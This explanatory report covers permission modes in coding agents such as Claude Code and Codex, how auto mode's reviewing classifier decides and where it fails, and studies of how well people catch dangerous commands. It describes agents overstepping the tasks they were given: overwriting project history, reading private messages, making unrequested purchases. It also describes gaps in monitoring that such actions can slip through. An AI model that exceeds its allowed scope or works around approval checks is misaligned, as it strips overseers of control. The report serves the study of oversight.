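# Permission settings and unsupervised run length in coding and computer-use agents

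## How a coding agent acts and when it asks for permission

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to work on software. The model opens and edits files, runs commands and receives the output. A computer-use agent instead clicks and types in a browser or on a desktop, as a person would. Well-known coding agents include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google), GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

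Coding and computer-use agents act on real machines and files, and a wrong command can delete work or publish a password. Their makers therefore built in permission settings, which determine what an agent may do without a person's approval. Users can tighten or loosen these settings. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside researchers published figures on how people use them and how long agents then run by themselves.

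### The agent loop

A language model by itself can only produce text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with software called a harness, which gives it tools for tasks such as reading files, editing files, and running terminal commands. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Each such step is called a tool call, or action.

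Anthropic's developer documentation describes the loop. A person writes a prompt, and the model responds with text, tool calls or both. The harness runs any calls and returns the results to the model, which responds again. This repeats until a response contains no tool calls. Listing the files in a folder might take one or two calls, while reorganising a login system and updating its tests can take dozens.

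The loop can also stop before the work is done, because the agent asks the user a question or the user interrupts. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent then waits for instructions. A user can also type a correction without stopping the agent. According to Anthropic, the model receives that message within the same turn, as soon as the current calls finish. Recording only when turns start and stop would therefore miss these corrections.

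A turn here means everything the agent does between one human message and the point where it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied the use of Claude Code and the company's other agent traffic, timed turns defined this way. The company's developer documentation instead uses "turn" for a single pass through the agent's loop. In its worked example, the model runs some failing tests, reads two files, makes an edit, reruns the tests and reports back, which is four turns by the documentation's definition but one by the study's. A session is one continuous piece of work and usually contains several turns.

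In this invented session, a developer runs a small online shop whose checkout page ignores discount codes. Claude Code is in Manual mode, where the harness requires the developer's approval for most edits and commands.

| Turn | What the developer wants | Tool calls | How the turn ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A fix for the discount codes | Search the project; read the checkout file; run the tests (permission prompt); edit the checkout file (permission prompt); run the tests (permission prompt) | The agent asks whether the discount comes off before or after sales tax |
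| 2 | The discount to come off before tax | Edit the checkout file (permission prompt); run the tests (permission prompt); search the tax tables | The developer presses Escape, because nothing is wrong with the tax tables |
| 3 | The tax tables left alone and the fix sent to the team | Save the change and push it to the team's online repository (permission prompt) | The agent reports that it has finished |

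That makes one session, three turns, nine tool calls and six permission prompts. A permission prompt pauses a turn but doesn't end it. Once the developer approves, the agent continues the same piece of work.

### Permission settings, from most prompts to fewest

Manual mode is at the cautious end of the range. The agent can read without asking, but it needs the user's approval for nearly everything else. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode is one step looser. It also lets the agent change files in the working folder and run common file commands, such as making a folder or moving a file, without asking. This removes two of the six prompts in the example. Anthropic suggests this mode for people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each one.

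By contrast, the user writes allow-rules one at a time. The rule `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run one test command without a prompt (Bash is the program that executes terminal commands). If the shop's developer had saved that rule, the agent would have run the tests all three times without asking, and Manual mode would have produced three prompts instead of six.

The permission rule `Bash(python:*)` allows almost anything, even though it names only one programming language, because a Python script can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats rules like this as equivalent in practice to allowing every terminal command. An agent in Manual mode can therefore rarely ask for permission, and anyone who classifies sessions by mode without checking the rules will misclassify that session.

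Users can also write deny rules, which block an action in every mode, and ask rules, which force a permission request. The harness enforces all of these. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never touch the database", only influences what the model attempts, and Anthropic warns that it does not change what the harness permits.

Another approach is a sandbox, in which the operating system confines the agent's commands to certain files and network connections, and the agent works freely inside those limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. With the setting that OpenAI recommends for most tasks, Codex reads and edits files in the project and runs routine local commands without asking. It asks before it uses the internet or goes outside the project. The nine calls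 in the example would produce one prompt, for the push to the team's repository.

The two loosest settings remove routine prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, while in bypass mode actions run without this check. The Codex mode names in the table below come from OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page. The Claude Code names and the sandbox pairing come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

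| Kind of setting | Claude Code | Codex | Prompts in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask every time | Manual (`default` in settings files) | `read-only` sandbox | 6 |
| Accept edits only | Accept edits (`acceptEdits`) | – | 4 |
| Allow-rules | Rules such as `Bash(npm test)` | Rules for the opening words of a command | 3, with a rule for the test command |
| Sandbox that asks at its boundary | Manual plus the Bash sandbox in "auto-allow" | Ask for approval (`workspace-write` with `on-request`) | 1 in Codex |
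| A model reviews in the user's place | Auto | Auto-review | 0, if the reviewer approves |
| Bypass | Bypass permissions (`bypassPermissions` or `--dangerously-skip-permissions`) | Full access (`danger-full-access` with `never`) | 0 |

Other products have similar settings under different names. Gemini CLI has an approval mode called "yolo" that approves every tool call and can be used with or without a sandbox, according to codenote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*, a post on a personal blog. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products, including Cursor, in April 2026. Fifteen showed approval prompts while the agent was running, 16 let users limit which files or services it could reach, and 14 accepted written policies. Wang and colleagues also wrote that no deployed system relied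 on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That is no longer true of Claude Code or Codex, whose reviewing models can approve an action without human involvement.

An agent that never asks for permission can still be tightly restricted. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, meant for automated scripts, refuses every action that would otherwise have caused a prompt. The session never waits for a person, but the agent can do little beyond reading and whatever the user approved in advance. A count of sessions without prompts would group this mode with bypass mode, even though the two give the agent nearly opposite permissions.

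Even bypass mode keeps a few checks. Claude Code still asks before it runs a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk. In a terminal, if nobody answers within two minutes, the harness refuses the command and the session continues. Users can turn this prompt off with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, where the agent can't damage the host computer.

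### How auto mode decides

New interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, so the way auto mode works affects much of the data.

When a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as `Bash(*)` or the Python rule above. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Narrow rules like `Bash(npm test)` still apply. The user's settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again once the session leaves auto mode.

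Each tool call then goes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that fits settles the matter:

1. The harness looks for a matching allow, ask or deny rule. With some exceptions for sensitive files and dangerous deletions, the rule decides.
2. Reading, and editing files in the working folder, go ahead. Exceptions include a list of protected files, such as the terminal's start-up scripts, and the first attempt to read something outside the folder, which causes a prompt.
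3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier: terminal commands, web requests, connections to outside services, and the launching of subagents (helper agents that take on part of the job).
4. If the classifier approves, the call runs. If it blocks the call, the model gets a reason back and can look for another way to do the task.

So the classifier does not check every call, although Anthropic's announcement could give the impression that it does. In the invented session, it would review four of the nine calls (three test runs and the push). By default, it allows a push to the repository the user is already working in, unless the content looks sensitive. With a narrow rule allowing the test command, the classifier would review only the push.

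Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two-stage review. A fast first pass gives a yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Only if it flags the action does a slower pass reason through the same material. Both passes receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Neither receives the agent's own commentary, so the agent can't use it to argue for an action. Neither receives the content of files or web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate filter screens that content before the agent gets it. Anthropic accepts the drawback that the classifier lacks some relevant context. For example, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

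The classifier also takes into account what the user has said in the conversation. If the user says "don't push", it blocks a push that it would otherwise allow. Permission has to be more specific. Telling the agent that it may force-push, which means overwriting a project's shared history, isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. In a long session, the harness condenses older messages to save space, so the classifier may no longer receive an early "don't push". A deny rule is a safer way to set a firm limit.

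If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty over the session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. Any allowed action resets the count of three, but the count of twenty resets only after it triggers a pause. Mistaken blocks alone should seldom trigger one. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate twenty wrong blocks would take about 5,000 calls. In practice wrong blocks probably cluster, since Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. When a script runs Claude Code with nobody to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Originally, the whole run ended at that point.

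Codex's counterpart, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, has a narrower role. It replaces the person who would have answered requests to leave the sandbox, but doesn't change the sandbox itself, so a test run inside the project is never reviewed. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main agent's purpose is to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

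Auto mode also affects run length (how much an agent does between two human inputs) independently of permission prompts, because the harness encourages the model to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. In auto mode, the agent in the invented session might never have asked about sales tax. The first two turns might then have been one longer turn containing the same work, perhaps with the wrong tax treatment. Run length could therefore increase after a switch to auto mode because the agent asks fewer questions, because the tasks are more ambitious, or both.

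### Permission, running time and supervision

A permission setting establishes only what an agent may do without asking. It doesn't determine how long the agent runs or whether anyone is watching, though people often treat all three as a single quantity called "autonomy".

An agent's permission setting doesn't show how long it worked or whether anyone was watching. A developer who asks in bypass mode which files are in a folder gives the agent complete freedom, but only for a few seconds' work. A Manual session left open over lunch with a permission prompt on the screen lasts an hour, but the agent gets nothing done. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gave an agent wide permission and started it at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m., presumably with nobody at the keyboard, and the engineer found three finished code changes in the morning. Someone else could use the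 same setting while following the agent's output on a second screen, ready to press Escape if something looked wrong, and the settings log would be identical.

Approving an action doesn't prove that the user read it. The 2026 autonomy study counted interruptions as well as approvals for a similar reason, since a user who has stopped approving each step may still be supervising by stepping in. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy seen in practice. The model stops to ask, the user picks a setting and interrupts, and the product supplies the default, so a change in any of them can change the measurements.

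Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's computer, so a user can count the turns and calls in a session. A company that sells a finished agent can count them across all its users, within its privacy rules. A company that sells access to a model for others to build on sees much less. Anthropic, for instance, has no reliable way to link separate requests from those customers into sessions.

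The measurements are meant to show how often people let agents act without approval, how many tool calls agents then make between human inputs, and how many minutes that takes, both in a typical turn and in the rare very long ones. They are also meant to show whether people who have stopped approving each action still supervise in some other way. The remaining question is how this compares with what agents can do, which researchers test by giving them tasks of known difficulty. From the results they estimate an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it is likely to complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Anthropic's researchers argue that agents could handle more independence than people give them, and call the difference a deployment overhang. The comparison depends on whether minutes of agent running time can be measured against hours of human work at all.

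## Counting how many users let agents act without approval

A claim such as "40% let the agent work without approval" could be about people or sessions. It could cover one permission setting or several, and new or experienced users. Each of these choices can change the percentage a lot, even if users behave the same way.

Take five invented developers who run 100 Claude Code sessions between them in a month, before auto mode existed:

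| Developer | Sessions | Started in bypass mode | Had no manual approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, who always uses bypass mode | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| B, who tried bypass mode once | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| C, who once clicked "don't ask again" for the test command | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| D, who has never changed a setting | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| E, who has never changed a setting | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 40 |

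Four different percentages correctly describe the same month. 25% of the sessions started in bypass mode, and 40% involved no manual approval. Among the developers, 60% (A, B and C) removed a prompt at least once, but only 20% (A alone) started most of their sessions in bypass mode.

### Choosing what to count

Counting sessions gives the most weight to the people who use the agent most, so it works for estimating how much agent work goes ahead without approval but describes the typical user poorly. The share of users who have ever done something, such as try bypass mode, tends to rise even if people's habits don't change, because Developer B, who tried it once, stays in the total permanently.

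"Without approval" is hard to define because a session can have no manual approvals for different reasons, such as bypass mode or a very small task. In three of B's four sessions without a manual approval, the agent only read files, which didn't require permission. In C's twelve, the saved rule covered the only command that would have required it.

Users can also change the mode partway through a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, starting Claude Code with `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` adds bypass mode to the modes that Shift+Tab cycles through, but doesn't switch it on. Such a session can start in Manual mode and run mostly in bypass mode, which a count of starting modes would miss.

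The share of sessions without approvals also depends on which sessions are counted. Scripts can run Claude Code with nobody present to approve anything, and including these sessions would raise the share but reveal little about how far people trust the agent. Anthropic's published session figures cover only interactive use.

### Auto-approval rises with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study grouped sessions by how many the user had already run. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, meaning no manual approval at all, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The increase was gradual, which Anthropic's researchers took as a sign that trust builds steadily.

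The study compares less experienced users with more experienced ones, so the doubling doesn't mean that twice as many sessions went without approval in early 2026 as a few months before. The average across all users could have stayed flat or even fallen over those months, because new users kept arriving.

Suppose that new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, and that each group runs half of all sessions. The average is 30%. If many new users then join and their group's share of sessions rises to 80%, the average drops to 24%, although nobody has become more cautious. Even if experienced users meanwhile went from 40% to 50%, the average would fall to 26%.

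Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of developers using AI agents was 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. When a product gains beginners this fast, the average freedom its users give agents can stay stable even as each user grants more over time.

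The rise with experience also has more than one possible cause. The experience data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to average almost five sessions a day, including weekends and holidays, to reach 750 by the time the study appeared. Some of these very heavy users may have auto-approved from their first week. If so, and if lighter users never reach 750 sessions, the curve would rise even if no individual changed their approval habits.

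Wu and colleagues' survey makes this explanation more plausible. They asked 203 developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. People seem to differ a good deal in how much freedom they give, whatever the task. (Most of the variation, about 70%, came from neither source, and these are people's own ratings, not their settings.)

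The effect of experience is also hard to separate from the effect of date. Everyone in the data started after the same September day, so the 750th sessions all fall late in the period, while first sessions are spread throughout it. Better models or a better product could have encouraged auto-approval in the later months, and some of that effect would look like experience. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session and compare users who reached the same session count in different months.

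The default setting at the time also contributed to the rise. New users started in Manual mode, so anyone who wanted fewer prompts had to learn how to remove them. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users configuring the product to match a preference they already had.

### The June 2026 figures

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published a second set of figures, for June. By then, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created at least one allow-rule for shell (terminal) commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for a whole programming language, such as `Bash(python:*)`.

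Anthropic didn't say what the 5% and the 43% are percentages of. If they are shares of all active command-line users, then 48% of users had a rule that let nearly anything run, and almost nobody who wrote a shell rule had written only narrow ones. If they are shares of the people who had written a rule, then about 24% of all users had a very broad rule. The first reading fits the wording better, but the two results differ enough that neither number should be quoted without the caveat.

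About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 20% | Sessions of users with under 50 sessions (late 2025 to early 2026) | No manual approval |
| Over 40% | Sessions of users with about 750 sessions (same period) | No manual approval |
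| 49.5% | Active command-line users (June 2026) | Has manually created a shell allow-rule |
| 62% | Users (published with the June figures) | Has used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 25% | Interactive sessions (published with the June figures) | Started in bypass mode |

The figures 40%, 62% and 25% can't show whether users are becoming more or less willing to let agents act without approval, because they measure different things. The 40% is a share of sessions, but only those of very experienced users. The 62% is a share of people, and includes anyone who clicked once, even months ago. The 25% is a share of all users' sessions, but it leaves out sessions that had no approvals for some other reason, such as a broad allow-rule. The invented developers at the start of this section produced 40%, 60% and 25% in a single month, with no trend.

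In June, the share of sessions without any manual approval was probably well above 25%, since auto mode and allow-rules also remove prompts. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't give that share, so there is no later figure to compare directly with those from February.

The one real trend over calendar time in the announcement is the share of users with allow-rules, which was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate it would have reached 100% in under a year, so growth was bound to slow. A saved rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so users who keep adding rules at the same pace will push the share up even if they are no more willing to take risks than before. But new users start with no rules and pull the share down, which makes such fast growth more striking.

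Anthropic presented the settings figures alongside its finding that users approve 97% of individual prompts, to argue that manual approval had already stopped working as a safeguard. That's no reason to think the figures are wrong. But the share of users who had loosened a setting was the kind of figure that best supported this argument, and the share who still worked mainly in Manual mode would have been just as relevant.

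### Auto mode becomes the default

Until the middle of 2026, a Claude Code user had to do something to get rid of permission prompts. That arrangement ended in stages, beginning with the preview that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced:

| Date (2026) | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March | Auto mode starts as a research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API access to follow |
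| Early June | Users on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry can opt in |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By 6 October | It becomes the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, Enterprise included |
| Late October | It starts to become the default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

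In June, Anthropic extended auto mode to companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider, according to its weekly release notes (Anthropic, 2026). These companies had to set a variable by hand to turn it on.

Enterprise users probably already start in auto mode in the terminal, but not yet in Claude's desktop and web apps. In August, auto mode was still optional for them, and Anthropic said it planned to change this within about a month. According to its documentation, terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. That change had arrived by 6 October, when Anthropic's changelog listed fixes to version 2.1.290. In a note of 22 October about Claude's other apps, however, Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before auto mode becomes the default for their organisations, and gave no date for the switch.

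Many sessions still start in Manual mode. It remains the default for organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, and for users with an old version of Claude Code or a model that auto mode doesn't support. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone. People who had chosen their own default keep it, though Anthropic asks many of them once whether they want to switch. Since mid-October, scripted runs with no specified mode also start in Manual mode, where the harness refuses any call that needs approval if nobody has arranged that approval.

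Before August, a session with no approvals on a non-trivial task meant that someone had chosen to allow it by typing an option, saving a rule or clicking a button. Since then, people who have never opened the settings have produced such sessions every day. If Anthropic repeated its February measurement now, the share for beginners would presumably jump far above 20%, but the jump would show only that most people leave defaults alone. The share might no longer rise with experience, and might even fall, if experienced users are the ones who know how to switch back to Manual mode.

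Auto mode also makes the allow-rule count misleading. The rules it suspends stay in the settings file, so a user with `Bash(python:*)` is still counted as letting the agent run any Python command without approval. Use of bypass mode could also fall sharply as people who only wanted fewer prompts move to auto mode, without people reviewing any more actions than before.

Departures from the default still reflect a decision, so it would be informative to know the share of users who switch back to Manual mode and the share who choose bypass mode even though auto mode is available. Anthropic could also use the staggered introduction to estimate the effect of the default itself. For several weeks from mid-August, new sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode while Enterprise sessions generally didn't, so Anthropic could compare how much each group's behaviour changed over those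 weeks.

Outsiders can now do some of this counting. Claude Code can send records of its activity to an employer's monitoring system, and on 15 October Anthropic added the permission mode and the classifier's verdict to the record of each decision on a tool call. A company can therefore tell whether a saved rule or the classifier allowed an action. Earlier outside work had less data. For example, jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code records from many companies to time agents' turns, but gave no figures for permission modes. Anyone who uses the new records has to group them by session first, because a session with 500 tool calls produces far more records than one with five.

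### When a company chooses for its staff

Some organisations adopted auto mode all at once. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made it the default for all 550 employees through managed settings, which an administrator applies to everyone. This adds 550 people to a count of auto mode users, though it was closer to one decision than 550.

The other companies in Anthropic's customer stories adopted auto mode for different reasons. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineer Kai Zhou had begun building a substitute that sent each proposed action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out, and Nuro now uses it across its research and engineering teams. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, wanted to stop engineers from turning off permission checks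 out of fatigue. Its own analysis found that auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May.

Even auto mode enthusiasts switch modes for some tasks. Zhou uses auto mode for all coding, but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's code on Zhou's behalf. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches from auto mode to "accept edits" when a session touches live infrastructure, and then checks each tool call manually. A survey with the question "which mode do you use?" would count both as auto mode users and miss the sessions in which they are most careful.

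Anthropic picked these customers to promote the feature. Their examples show that whole companies have adopted auto mode, but not how many have, or how many considered it and declined.

### Independent counts from public settings files

Researchers outside Anthropic can't see its usage data, but they can look for settings files that developers have published with their code. In January 2026, the cybersecurity company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from GitHub. Each contained the permissions a developer had given Claude Code for one project.

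Rules that allow any Python program appeared in 14.5% of the files, and rules that allow any Node.js (JavaScript) program in 14.4%. Only 2.6% let the agent start a new shell and run any command in it. Permission to delete files appeared in 22.2%, and permission to push code to an online repository in 19.7%. Just 1.1% of the files contained any deny rule.

According to UpGuard, Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, and the proposed rule may cover a command with any arguments. A developer who accepts the offer while trying to fetch one web page may end up letting the agent fetch any web page. Some of the broad rules behind the percentages are therefore ones that Claude Code suggested and users accepted without much thought.

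The headline of UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), greatly overstates the data. The "1 in 5" comes from the rules for deleting files and pushing code. Allowing either action is risky but doesn't give an agent unrestricted access to a computer. The study also counted settings files rather than developers, and one developer may have a dozen projects with a file in each. The files aren't typical either, because developers normally keep them out of shared repositories.

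UpGuard's warning about `find`, a program that searches for files, needs correcting. The company listed the `find` rule, which appeared in 29% of the files, as a way to run arbitrary commands. `find` can run other commands through its `-exec` option, but Claude Code's documentation excludes that option from what a general `find` rule allows, as Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scanning the Harness*. Their own scanner had also wrongly flagged `find` rules as dangerous, and the second program they wrote to check it gave the same result because both relied on the same wrong assumption. They consulted the documentation in September 2026, so the exception may be newer than UpGuard's files.

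Another study produced a much lower count than UpGuard's. It examined 2,660 public repositories containing a set-up for an AI coding agent and found very broad permission to run commands in 67 of them, or 2.5%. However, most of the repositories had no settings file to check. Among the 533 that had either settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a session), the share was 12.6%.

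That figure's similarity to UpGuard's 14.5% is probably a coincidence. Kapner and colleagues included shells, several programming languages and other tools in their category, while UpGuard's figure is for Python alone. They also searched in places that favour repositories advertising or distributing agent tools, and people who publish a set-up for others to copy may well tidy it first. They don't present their repositories as a random sample, and they measured what the files declare, not what any agent did.

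Neither count is much use for measuring bypass mode. A user can turn it on with an option typed at launch, which leaves nothing in the repository. If a project's settings file makes it the default, current versions of Claude Code ignore that setting and start in Manual mode. The default takes effect only from the user's personal settings. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide to finding traces of agents in public code, notes that some developers publish their personal configuration in separate repositories, known as dotfiles. Those would be a better place to look for bypass mode, though people who publish their dotfiles are not typical users.

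Public files can't resolve the question about Anthropic's 43% either. Between 14.5% and about 29% of UpGuard's files had a rule for Python, Node.js or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. But someone with several projects has several chances to save such a rule, so if rules are spread fairly evenly, the share of users with one must be higher than the share of files. The files also date from about five months earlier.

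### Codex, Cursor, Copilot and other products

Searches of the research literature found no comparable figures for Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, either for the share of sessions run without approval or for the share of users who have turned off the prompts. The companies that make these tools can count both and may have published figures elsewhere.

Configuration files in public repositories rarely declare tool permissions, so they reveal little about how many users let agents act without approval. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports a search of 6,145 public configuration files for AI agents, of which only 31 (about 0.5%) declared any. The counts were 2 of 443 files for Cursor and 1 of 261 for Copilot. These Cursor and Copilot files hold written instructions for the model, such as how to format code, so a lack of permissions in them doesn't mean that users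 approve everything by hand.

Even if each company released a figure, comparisons would be unreliable because the agents have different default settings. OpenCode, another coding agent, allows actions inside the project without asking, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents. It asks mainly before leaving the project folder, reading a file of passwords or similar secrets, or continuing to repeat itself in a loop. A cautious person who keeps OpenCode's default settings will get few approval prompts, while the same person using Claude Code in early 2026 would have had dozens.

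Saved rules also differ in how much they allow. When an OpenCode user chooses "always allow" for `git commit`, which saves changes to a project's history, the rule covers only that kind of command (`git commit *`). OpenCode uses a built-in list of about 130 commands to decide how specific each rule should be. Counting users with allow-rules would put this rule in the same category as one that allows all Python commands.

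The survey by Wu and colleagues, run in August and September 2026, comes closest to providing evidence across products. Of its 203 respondents, 79% used Claude Code, 59% used Copilot's agent mode and about half used Codex. As safeguards, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% said they restricted what the agent could access. More than half gave agents a high degree of independence in testing, compared with about a third in planning.

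Those answers can't be broken down by product, because 91% of respondents used at least two agents. The sample came from social media posts and a paid survey panel, and the researchers weren't trying to represent developers in general. The survey also ran during the weeks when Anthropic switched its default, so some respondents who said they required approval before risky actions may have been thinking of prompts that Claude Code had already stopped showing them.

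## Judging whether people still supervise

A permission prompt protects users only if they would refuse a harmful action. Counting the sessions that have prompts can't show whether users would refuse one. To find out, researchers have measured how often users refuse actions and how often they interrupt and correct the agent. They have also planted a dangerous command among ordinary ones in experiments.

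### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. Anthropic doesn't say whether both figures measure the same thing, but if they do, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users reading prompts less carefully would produce that drop, but so would better models proposing fewer bad commands. The spread of auto mode should have raised the refusal rate, because the people who stayed in Manual mode were presumably more careful.

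Anthropic took the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show that. Most of the commands that an agent proposes are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Suppose that an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and that 10 of the commands are dangerous:

| Invented reviewer | Refusals | Approval rate | Dangerous commands stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
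| Refuses only the dangerous commands | 10 | 99% | 10 |
| Refuses the dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones that seem unnecessary | 30 | 97% | 10 |
| Refuses 30 harmless commands that seem slow | 30 | 97% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The best reviewer here approves a larger share of commands than Claude Code's users do, and of two reviewers with the same 97% approval rate, one stops all of the dangerous commands and the other stops none. Auto mode's classifier also approves nearly everything, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the test on Anthropic's staff. To judge a reviewer, you need to know which commands were dangerous and what share of them the reviewer refused.

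Anthropic supported its interpretation by comparing commands with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. But people would reject plans far more often than commands even if they read both with equal care. A plan covers a whole task and offers many points to disagree with, while a request to run the tests gives the user little to object to. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a better one.

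### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

For a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

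The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed every command alongside auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

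Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. But unless Anthropic chose the moment for the dangerous command at random, part of the fall could have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also explains only a small part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

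The setting probably made people look less careful than they are on their own machines. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they could reasonably assume a study environment contained nothing worth protecting. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 82% of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

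The classifier's 89% also comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee had asked for, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so human review had worked in those cases. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers depend on.

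Outside researchers Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, that the automatic checkers in three coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions.

### When people refuse more often

People caught far more in an experiment with no connection to Anthropic. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

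Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so a participant saw one every two or three prompts, and each prompt described the action in plain language. A Claude Code user may approve dozens of harmless technical commands before a dangerous one appears. The result also depends on what counts as overreach. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task but which few travellers would mind. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

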